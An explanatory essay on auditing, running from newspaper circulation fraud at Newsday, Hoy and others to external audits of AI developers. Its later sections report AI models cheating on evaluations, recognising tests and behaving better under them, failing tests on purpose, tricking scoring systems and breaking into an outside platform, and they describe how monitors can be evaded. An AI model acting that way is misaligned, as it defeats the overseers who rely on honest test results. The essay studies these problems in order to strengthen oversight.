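An auditor can't interview every subscriber, but a small random sample is often enough to detect false subscriptions. Suppose that 17% of a newspaper's subscriptions are false, and that the auditor picks 20 at random and can always recognize a false one. Each has an 83% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. The auditor therefore has about a 98% chance of finding at least one false subscription.

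Smaller frauds take more checks to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false subscription, an auditor needs 59 checks if 5% of subscriptions are false and 299 if 1% are.

It takes more work to measure a fraud than to detect one. If an auditor checks *n* subscriptions and a share *p* turn out to be false, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 checks and a false rate of 5%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3% and 7%. AAM's chief executive must report adjustments above 5% to the board, but this sample is too small to tell whether the newspaper is above that threshold. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

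The size of the edition hardly affects these calculations. A specimen report in the Alliance for Audited Media's *Insert Verification Service*, which checks whether newspapers contain the right advertising leaflets, describes a test of 350 packages from a Sunday edition of 412,892 copies. That is less than 0.1% of the edition, but the auditors took the packages from 220 of the 580 delivery routes. Spreading the sample out matters because mistakes and fraud often cluster, for example on the routes of one careless or dishonest contractor.

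All of these figures assume that every copy had a chance of being selected. If the false sales are all in street vending and the auditor samples only home subscribers, it will find none of them, however many subscribers it checks. An auditor should therefore compare the list it samples from with the total the newspaper claims. If the newspaper claims 100,000 copies and the list has 80,000 subscribers, the other 20,000 copies need a different test.

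People who don't answer the telephone cause a similar problem. An invented subscriber can't answer, so if the auditor replaces everyone who doesn't answer with another name, the sample will lose the fake subscriptions the auditor is looking for.

### The access AI evaluators had in 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only a paying customer's access, but an evaluator can get much more without asking when a model's weights are public. METR tested models with public weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those tests as done with no company involvement, and its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. But public weights come without training records or anyone from the company to explain them.

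For its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through a remote interface to the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. The version without safeguards let METR test the model's abilities on tasks the finished model might refuse. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about key claims.

METR's results show why an evaluator needs more than a list of scores. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer that reported only one of them could have chosen the one that suited it best.

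METR had seen more of how companies use AI internally in an earlier pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start running without human permission on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop. The assessment window was one month, and a company could withdraw without public notice. By contrast, AAM's rules require a publisher that resigns to complete an audit of the figures it has already released.

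Among AI evaluations, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports most resemble an auditor's examination of records. For the 2025 review, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in another Anthropic report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions. This is the closest AI evaluators have come to a circulation auditor's deduction, although there was no figure to deduct from.

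These reviews still left out much of a model's development. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but those tests don't show how the company uses those versions internally.

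In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The same month, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, and the research organizations Goodfire and Transluce.

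The two embedded pilots have different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Both pilots are a large advance on testing through a remote interface.

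They also fall some way short of the access an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

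By December there was a public dispute about the assessment's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Whoever is right, an AAM auditor would not have faced this dispute, because AAM decides which records it needs.

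More such disputes seem likely. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two evaluators can both say they audited a developer even if one spent three weeks using a remote interface and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to distinguish such audits. A level describes how confident the auditor can be rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

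**AAL-1, limited assurance,** usually covers one system over a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions through a remote interface, can switch off the filters, and reads the model's reasoning and a few internal documents. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but relies largely on what the company says for everything else, and so can't rule out undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

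**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internal workings, reviews records of computing use and samples of training logs, and interviews staff in several departments. It also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should catch sloppy work and selective reporting of favorable results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

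**AAL-3 (high assurance)** audits last several years and give the auditor full access to weights and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision. Continuous monitoring and a full account of computing use should reveal most concealment, including large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. The main remaining danger is very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

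At **AAL-4, very high assurance,** auditors treat the company as a capable opponent that will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs and take apart samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A wholly new method of evasion could still succeed.

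Both higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and possibly AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the lowest level fairly well. The pilots inside OpenAI have some features of AAL-2, such as time on site, but none meets all of its requirements. AAM doesn't fit neatly into the scale. Its right to see any record at any time resembles AAL-3, yet it normally audits once a year and relies heavily on samples and on documents that the publisher supplies. A strong right of access is easy to write into a contract, so an AI auditor could ask for it long before it could afford to use all of it.

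### Auditing a claim about safeguards

Suppose a developer announces that in October its safeguards blocked 98% of requests for help breaking into computers. The table shows how an auditor could adapt each step of a newspaper audit to this claim.

| Newspaper audit | AI audit | False claim it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Certified statement | A signed definition of the model, period, harmful request and block | A definition that the developer chose after seeing the results |
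| Pressroom reports | Logs of requests, answers and changes to the safeguards | Results from tests that nobody ran |
| Newsprint invoices | Customers' bills and computing bills | Complete-looking logs that leave out some use |
| Unsold returns | Complaints and incident reports | Failures that the developer counted as blocks |
| Prices and discounts | Customers with weaker safeguards | A figure that excludes the riskiest use |
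| Distributors' records | Logs from companies that resell the model | Protection that works only on the developer's own site |
| Subscriber interviews | Random conversations and the auditor's own attacks | Harmful requests that the safeguards never noticed |

The auditor should start by checking whether the logs are complete. If customers paid for a trillion tokens in October and the logs contain 900 billion, a tenth of the usage is missing. A bill from an outside data center would be better evidence than the developer's own accounts because the data center has no stake in the claim, but a developer that owns its data centers can't provide such a bill.

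The 98% figure may also be too high. Suppose the safeguards blocked 49,000 requests, and the developer's staff found another 1,000 that got through. The developer divides 49,000 by 50,000 and gets 98%, but its staff may have found only the failures that were easy to find.

To look for the rest, the auditor draws a random sample of 20,000 from the 10 million conversations that the safeguards let through. It finds four in which the model helped with a break-in. That suggests 2,000 failures in total, and a block rate of 49,000 ÷ 51,000, or 96%. Because the sample contains only four failures, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 5,100, and the block rate anywhere from 91% to 99%. The auditor therefore can't reject the claim.

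A sample of 200,000 with 40 failures narrows the range to 95–97%, so the claim of 98% looks false. Auditing for a rare failure therefore takes far more checks than auditing newspaper subscriptions, where a large fraud might affect one name in six.

The auditor should also sample the blocked requests. If a fifth of them were harmless, perhaps students' questions about computer security, the safeguards stopped only 39,200 harmful requests and missed 2,000, a block rate of 95%.

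After checking past records, the auditor can run new tests. It might write 400 harmful requests that the developer has never seen and try them first on the version without safeguards. If that version can't give useful help with a request, the auditor drops it, because a refusal from the public version would be little evidence that the safeguards work. The auditor then sends the remaining requests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't give the auditor special treatment.

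Suppose all 400 requests pass the first test and 28 get past the safeguards. The block rate is then 93%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. This doesn't refute the claim about October, because an expert auditor's requests are probably harder to recognize than the average customer's. The auditor should report the two figures separately. It should also point out that even at a 98% block rate, a criminal who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

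Repeating some of the developer's own tests is also useful. The Frontier Model Forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, and notes that reruns often reveal errors in how a company ran a test. A model can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, as AAM does for coin-operated racks. The auditor also needs to know that it has the right model, and Brundage and colleagues propose comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and public versions.

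None of these checks puts a ceiling on a claim the way a newsprint invoice does. Every newspaper uses paper, so the invoice limits how many copies a publisher can plausibly claim, and it comes from another company. Computing bills can similarly limit how much a developer could have trained or run a model, so an auditor could use them to test a claim about the size of a training run. But a harmful answer costs about as much to produce as a harmless one of the same length, so no supplier's bill would show that a safeguard had failed. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful requests people might make, either.

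AAM's rule on deductions carries over more easily. If a developer claims to have blocked 980 of 1,000 test requests but can produce transcripts for only 940 of those blocks, the auditor should certify a block rate of 94%. For broader claims, Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Deductions are harder to apply to claims without numbers. If a developer says its model is safe, the auditor can decline to support the statement but can't reduce it by a percentage.

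### Trade secrets and security

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than publishers do. A competitor with a newspaper's subscriber list could poach some readers, but a thief with a model's weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and every outsider with access increases the risk of theft.

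An auditor can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices or on computers that the developer has secured. It can also divide the work, so that the person who examines the weights never sees the customer logs. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", who study confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it.

Both the developer and the auditor need secrecy, because a developer that can see the auditor's tests can train its next model to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried software from OpenMined that runs an evaluation inside a protected part of a chip, so that each side can keep its material from the other. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

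An audit can also expose customers' secrets. The audit of the 98% claim involved 200,000 private conversations, and many people would object to an auditor reading them. A program could remove names and pick out suspicious conversations for a person to read, but it would miss some. The auditor could estimate how many by adding 100 invented harmful conversations to the sample. If the program picks out 80 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of the real ones too, so the true number of failures is probably nearer 50 than the 40 it found. This estimate holds only if the invented conversations are as hard to recognize as the real ones.

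An AI auditor adopting AAM's confidentiality rule should remove one provision, which lets the board authorize other uses of members' records. If AI developers had seats on the auditor's board, they could vote on whether to open a competitor's files.

Some developers will also call a document a trade secret because it is embarrassing. The auditor may not know what the document contains, and the developer has an interest in withholding it, so neither can settle the dispute alone. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation with a quick decision. The mediator could read the document and release all of it to the auditor, release part of it, or confirm that the audit doesn't need it.

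## Detecting staged evidence and deception

Full access to a publisher's records is little help if the people who write them are lying. Between about 2000 and 2004, staff at Newsday, a large daily newspaper on Long Island, and at Hoy, its Spanish-language sister paper, produced false paperwork for ABC's auditors and, near the end, false customers. Nine people later pleaded guilty, and the prosecutors' documents give an unusually full account of the deception.

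### How Newsday invented its sales

Both papers belonged to the Tribune Company. *In the Matter of Tribune Company* (2006), an order against the company by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes their methods. The papers' publishers had set ambitious circulation goals, and the circulation staff met them by inventing sales. The same staff signed the distributors' contracts, decided how many copies each distributor received, recorded the unsold copies and approved the payments. So the people who needed a higher figure also controlled nearly every document that an auditor would use to check it.

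One way to inflate circulation was to sell newspapers to a distributor and secretly refund the money. Suppose a distributor takes 20,000 extra copies a day at 30 cents each and throws them away. It pays the newspaper $6,000, and the newspaper pays it $6,000 for "cartage" that never happened. An auditor who compares copies with revenue will find the right amount of money. The newsprint invoices will match too, because the newspaper did print the copies. The fraud shows up only in the cost of distribution, which is too high by at least 30 cents for each of these copies.

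The largest scheme of this kind that prosecutors described involved a group of delivery companies on Long Island. From April 2002 to May 2004, they took up to 30,000 copies every weekday and 50,000 on Sundays, and Newsday reported almost all of the copies to ABC as sold in shops. Actual sales never exceeded 7,000 on a weekday or 10,000 on a Sunday, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Former Employees and Contractors of Newsday and Hoy Plead Guilty* (2006).

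The staff also counted copies that nobody had bought. They delivered newspapers for up to ninety days to people who had not ordered them, and sent weekday papers to readers who had paid only for Sundays. They claimed that sponsors had paid for copies given to schools. They also recorded unsold copies under the wrong day. If dealers returned 5,000 copies on a Wednesday, the staff could record some of them under a Saturday or a holiday, which advertisers cared less about or which ABC's rules left out of the average.

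Hoy's fraud was smaller but proportionally much worse. According to the complaint summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Employees of Newsday and Hoy Arrested* (2005), a Chicago distributor told a manager in 2003 that it was reporting 3,000 sales a day but making 2,000. The manager replied that 3,000 was a "good number" for Hoy. Later that year another manager proposed that a distributor report 15,000 sales in Chicago when it was making 5,000. In New Jersey a distributor reported 6,000, sold 3,000 and destroyed the rest.

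The SEC's figures, for the six months to September of each year, show how the gap grew:

| Daily edition | Reported | Actual | Overstatement, as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday, 2002 | 579,000 | 509,000 | 14% |
| Newsday, 2003 | 580,000 | 455,000 | 27% |
| Hoy, 2002 | 78,000 | 52,000 | 50% |
| Hoy, 2003 | 94,000 | 52,000 | 81% |

Newsday lost 54,000 real sales in a year and reported a gain of 1,000. A publisher that has inflated one year's figure can't report the true figure the next year without showing a steep drop, so it has to invent enough copies to cover both the earlier inflation and any new losses. The fraud becomes easier to detect over time, but by then it has also done more damage.

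### Sales staged for the auditors

ABC's auditors interviewed distributors, and Newsday prepared the distributors for the interviews. The complaint alleged that the paper's liaison to ABC helped give distributors a list of questions beforehand and told them how to answer. When Tribune's own auditors began examining Hoy's sales in Chicago, the liaison told a distributor to fabricate bills from nonexistent distributors, and the distributor set up accounts in their names. The liaison later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in 2007 Newsday admitted that its staff had coached distributors to lie.

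Early in 2004, auditors from ABC and Tribune were asking about the delivery companies on Long Island. Newsday's circulation director and the liaison suggested that ABC's auditors watch the sales in person. Managers stationed newspaper sellers at more than 100 locations and recruited customers, many of them Newsday employees, to buy copies every day for several days. ABC's auditors saw people buying newspapers and had no way of knowing that these people would not be there the following week.

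The auditors had let the newspaper choose what they would observe and when. Advertisers who sued Newsday alleged that this was normal and that the paper routinely knew audit dates and the routes auditors would inspect, according to Courthouse News. A judge dismissed the advertisers' racketeering claims but let their fraud and unjust enrichment claims go ahead.

### How the fraud came out

In February 2004, before the staged sales, three restaurants and a real estate firm sued Newsday and Hoy. They alleged that the papers and their distributors had conspired to mislead ABC, kept false computer files and thrown away bundles of newspapers. Tribune denied the allegations but began an internal investigation the same month, and ABC reopened its audit.

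The company later raised its estimate of the overstatement. In June, Newsday said it would cut its weekday figure by about 40,000 copies, according to *Newspapers Face Crisis In Circulation Confidence*, from the advertising news site MediaPost. In September, Tribune cut it by another 50,000 to 60,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune Reduces Newspapers’ Circulation Figures Again*.

ABC then finished what it called its "most intensive" audit yet, in which auditors telephoned individual subscribers. Newsday had claimed average weekday sales of 579,599 for the twelve months to September 2003. ABC put the true figure at 481,816, according to MediaPost's *Long-Awaited Audit Shows Major Discrepancies In Newsday Circulation*, which was 97,783 copies, or 16.9%, below the claim. ABC found false figures for subscriptions, street and shop sales, and sponsored copies. The arrangement with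 the delivery companies could have accounted for at most 30,000 of the missing copies, even at its height, so an auditor who stopped after uncovering that scheme would have missed most of the fraud. Newsday's own first estimate had covered about two-fifths of it.

The nine people who pleaded guilty included Hoy's former publisher, Newsday's circulation director and two distributors. In August 2008, a judge sentenced each to five years' probation, and none went to prison. Their fines totaled $410,000, and four forfeited another $290,000, according to *Newsday/Hoy*, a case update from the prosecutors.

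The newspapers paid far more. By December 2007 they had repaid advertisers about $83 million and agreed to forfeit $15 million to the government, which in return did not prosecute them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Newsday and Hoy Agree to Resolve Criminal Inquiry* (2007) also lists reforms at the papers. Named senior officers now had to attest personally to the circulation figures, and the finance department shared responsibility for preparing them. The papers would also test their distributors in the field. Involving the finance department was probably the most useful change, because the fraud had depended on one department controlling all the records.

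### Chicago, Dallas and a magazine

John Cruickshank, the new publisher of the Chicago Sun-Times, could notice the missing revenue because the paper's staff had done less than Newsday's to make the money match the reported sales. An inquiry by the paper's owner identified three methods of inflating circulation, according to MediaPost's *Hollinger Discloses More Newspaper Circ 'Inflation,' Sets $27 Million Ad Comp Plan*. Two of them hid unsold copies. In the third, staff faked sales by using money from recycling old papers to buy new ones through a charity programme for schools.

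The Sun-Times fraud also started small. In the year to March 1997, the paper overstated its weekday sales by an average of 2,814 copies. By March 2003 the figure was 50,191, and a year later it was over 70,000, though ABC never published an audit with that last figure. The paper eventually gave advertisers $31.8 million in cash and free space, according to Mark Fitzgerald, a trade journalist.

The Dallas Morning News overstated its circulation by much less, 5% on Sundays and 1.5% on other days, and repaid $23 million, according to the Associated Press report *Belo to pay advertisers $23 million to compensate for inflated circulation figures* (News On 6, 2004). Its owner, Belo, blamed overzealous circulation managers and poor checks on returned copies. The managers had offered contractors cash and trips for meeting their goals (*Overzealous Circulation Managers Blamed for Belo's Numbers*,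 MediaPost).

Shareholders who sued Belo alleged that a distributor had recorded his superiors telling him to lie to auditors. They alleged that he sent a letter and one of his tapes to Belo's chief executive in January 2003, a year and a half before the company disclosed the problem, and that he later lost his route. Layton (2005) reported in *Belo Stockholders Cry Foul* that the chief executive acknowledged receiving the letter and tape. The chief executive said the company had investigated, fired several circulation managers and concluded there was no larger problem, and he called the lawsuit meritless.

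In November 2003, during a court case over a contract dispute, executives at the magazine publisher Gruner + Jahr admitted that the company had knowingly overstated sales of Rosie, the magazine it had published with the entertainer Rosie O'Donnell, according to MediaPost's *Agency Execs* (2003). The company argued in its defence that its estimate differed from ABC's audited total by only 1.6%, and that ABC allowed 2%, as reported in MediaPost's *Gruner + Jahr Exec Resigns In Aftermath Of Rosie Trial*. ABC presumably meant the tolerance for honest errors in estimating newsstand sales, but a publisher that knows the tolerance in advance can add nearly 2% every time with little fear of a penalty.

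### Whether the audit worked

Morton wrote in 2004 that an ABC audit had discovered the inflation at Newsday and Hoy. He could recall no more than half a dozen cases of circulation fraud in over thirty years of analysing newspapers, though he thought publishers had quietly settled others. Scott Harding, a former chairman of ABC, also thought the small number of incidents showed the system was working.

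Slate took the opposite view, calling ABC a captive of the industry it monitored. It pointed out that ABC did not seem to have uncovered any of the recent frauds, and quoted an ABC executive as conceding that "if there is a real concerted effort to cheat, it can work".

The dates support Slate's account. Four advertisers made detailed allegations against Newsday before ABC reopened its audit, even though ABC had been auditing the paper every year. ABC later recalled its audit report for the year to September 2002 because it lacked enough information to verify the figures, according to the trade magazine Editor & Publisher. It also withdrew its unqualified opinions (statements that the figures were materially fair) for the two years before that. At the Sun-Times, the fraud ran for about seven years before a new publisher noticed it.

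Harding's argument is weak, because an auditor that can't detect fraud will also report few cases of it. The publishers' own investigations provide better evidence. Tribune audited all of its daily newspapers after the scandal and found no material misstatements outside Newsday and Hoy. Belo's inquiry cleared its other papers too. Both companies had reasons to hope for that result, but they also faced lawsuits and prosecutors who would have punished another false statement severely. ABC's president, Michael Lavery, was therefore probably right to say that the scandals were not the tip of an iceberg.

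ABC seems to have been good at measuring circulation once it suspected fraud, but poor at noticing fraud. It produced its final figure for Newsday after its auditors had stopped relying on documents from the circulation department. In an ordinary year ABC relied on those documents, and nobody checked its work. The SEC found that Tribune had never evaluated ABC's procedures or separately verified its findings, yet had repeated the figures to investors.

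Some warning signs were visible without any access to the publisher. According to Slate, Newsday had reported fifteen consecutive half-yearly increases in circulation while most newspapers were flat or shrinking. An auditor can't accuse a publisher of fraud for doing well, but it can spend more time on the publishers whose results are hardest to explain.

### ABC's new assumption about fraud

In July 2004 the Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC) censured Newsday, Hoy and the Sun-Times and adopted the principles of the American accountants' standard on fraud, according to MediaPost's *Circ Audit Bureau Censures Big Papers, Adopts Stricter Policies*. The accountants had issued that standard almost two years earlier, in October 2002, according to the Illinois Auditor General's *2004 Illinois Audit Advisory*.

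ABC's auditors would now assume a risk of fraud in every audit, even at a publisher with a clean record. They would contact subscribers and check newsstand sales directly, in addition to their existing procedures. Jennifer Saba, who reported on the changes in 2005, quoted an ABC executive who compared them to airport security, which does not strip-search everyone but adds new measures when something gets through.

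An auditor who trusts a publisher will accept a complete set of invoices, but one who allows for fraud will first ask who could have written them and whether anyone outside that group can confirm them. At Newsday, the circulation staff could have written all of the invoices.

ABC also tightened a rule that had let publishers lawfully hide days with low circulation by leaving them out of their averages. Newsday had left out 31 days in the year to September 2003, and ABC's new limit for newspapers was ten.

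ABC stopped short of a forensic audit, which actively searches for fraud. Harding said this would be unrealistic "unless you have auditors housed at the publications 365 days a year". The bureau planned to hire about 20 more auditors at roughly $33,000 a year each. Nearly a third of its existing auditors had worked there for less than a year, and some would have faced circulation managers with decades of experience.

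Harding was right that constantly auditing nearly 1,400 newspapers would have been very expensive, but ABC could have chosen a few papers at random each year for a forensic audit, without publishers knowing who would be next. The largest dailies could have afforded an occasional audit of this kind. They paid ABC annual dues of only $8,800, after an initial audit deposit of $7,800, while Newsday and Hoy took in $622 million in 2003.

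### A developer that picks its best result

A developer can mislead an evaluator without falsifying any records, either by submitting a version of its model that customers will never use or by testing many versions and publishing the best score.

The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from millions of votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Developers care a great deal about the ranking because newspapers and investors follow it.

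*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

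Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. If a developer submits several versions and keeps the highest score, it keeps the best luck too. In symbols, if the measured score of version *k* is *s*ₖ, then for any number of versions above one:

E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*ₖ]

The researchers showed this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of the votes, but four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two different versions of a model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

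Testing more versions gives a bigger advantage. A margin of error of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about ten, so the expected best score is about six points too high with two identical copies and about 20 points too high with 27. If the versions differ, some of the gain is real, since the developer has found out which one people prefer. A fresh round of votes on the winner alone would separate the real gain from luck, because luck would not carry over.

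Developers can also train on what they learn from the site. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased from 0 to 70%. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Several of the researchers had a stake in the criticism because they worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site and which had complained about its treatment there. Their test with identical models does not depend on trusting their motives, because anyone with access could repeat it.

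Meta's public entry raised a different problem because it was not the model that Meta released for general use. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked near the top in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the released version to the ranking, where it did much worse, and tightened their policy to require reproducible results. Singh and colleagues proposed going further by permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private entries, for example three versions at a time.

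An AI auditor should adopt both proposals in some form. A developer could still test as many versions as it liked on its own computers, but once it asked for an independent test, it would have to accept publication of the result. The auditor should also publish how many versions the developer submitted, so that readers can discount a score that is the best of 27. ABC's reports similarly list the days that a newspaper leaves out of its average.

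### A model that recognises a test

Unlike the newspapers that circulation auditors count, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, the results will be too reassuring even if the developer is honest. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by failing tests on purpose.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each model a transcript and asked, in several ways, whether the transcript came from a test. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In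 each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may well do better.

These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not what it notices or acts on unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, provided that the models answer honestly. Nobody has checked whether they do. The study's sample of real use came from public sources and may differ from the conversations any one company handles. Small choices of method also affected the scores. The model that had written a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

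Earlier research had looked at what models do unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of some runs. They also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals for evaluation awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. These experiments are the strongest reason to take the problem seriously, because they link a model's recognition of a test to its behaviour.

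A hypothetical example shows how much test recognition could distort an audit's results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which is roughly consistent with a score of 0.89. The auditor would then see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, while customers would see it in 8% of conversations. The audit would detect the problem but understate it by a factor of four, and would miss it entirely if the model recognised every test.

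In 2026, AI agents also tried to trick an evaluation's scoring system, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

METR has looked for such behaviour in the reasoning that models write down as they work. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system reviewed that reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Li and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

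### Defences that carry over to AI

**Unannounced checks** would have defeated Newsday's staged sales. Suppose the newspaper had 1,000 outlets and could plant customers at 100 of them. If the auditors had visited 20 outlets at random without notice, they would have met planted customers at only about two. Unannounced repeat measurements were also part of the system that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

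An AI auditor can do the same by using ordinary customer accounts on dates that the developer doesn't know. This guards against the developer supplying a special version of the model, but not against a model that recognises tests from the content of the requests, which it can do even if nobody warned the company. To address that, the auditor needs a random sample of records from real use, where there was no test to recognise. Such records may contain no example of a rare and dangerous request, so the auditor will still need some artificial tests. It should measure how easily models can recognise these tests, as Li and colleagues recommend, and publish that result beside the score.

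**Outside evidence** has to come from people who don't depend on the audited party. Newsday's distributors were separate companies, but the newspaper paid them and could coach them. Subscribers had no reason to lie, which is why ABC's telephone calls to them were so useful. In an AI audit, the closest equivalent is an outside data center's bills. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a list of questions about its GPT-5 tests, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers are useful, but like a publisher's statement, they need to be checked against other evidence.

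An auditor shouldn't rely only on a model's own account of what it is doing. Measurements of the model's internal activity are harder to fake, but the methods are still immature and require access that few evaluators have. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use is cruder but easier to interpret.

**Protected whistleblowers** matter because a company needs accomplices to commit fraud. Dozens of people must have known about the customers at more than 100 locations, and former contractors in Dallas told Layton that everyone knew about the false figures there. But the Dallas distributor sent his tape to the company, which had the most to lose from it. He needed a way to reach ABC directly and a guarantee that he would keep his route.

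OpenAI's current arrangement would not have helped him much, because it limits whom Apollo's team can talk to without involving the company. An auditor should insist on a confidential channel open to all employees and contractors, and developers should promise in their contracts not to punish anyone who uses it. Fewer people may know about a deception at an AI company than at a newspaper, since a handful of engineers can choose which version of a model to submit. If a model deceives its developer as well as the auditor, there may be no human witness.

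**Liability for false statements** gave prosecutors a case against Newsday's staff, who had sent their figures to advertisers through ABC. Tribune had repeated the figures in its reports to investors, so the SEC became involved too. The threat of prosecution did not prevent the fraud, perhaps because the people involved did not expect to be caught. It made repayment more likely, and the papers' cooperation was one reason they avoided prosecution.

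Fines can deter only the people responsible for a model, so a named executive at the developer should sign a statement that identifies the version tested, confirms that customers receive the same version, lists every result from the independent tests and discloses any sign that the model recognised the tests. The developer should also have to keep that version and its test logs for several years. Newspapers did not have to keep their records after an audit, and when ABC re-examined Newsday's 2002 figures, too few records remained to check them.

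## Checking the measurers: ad impressions and accreditation

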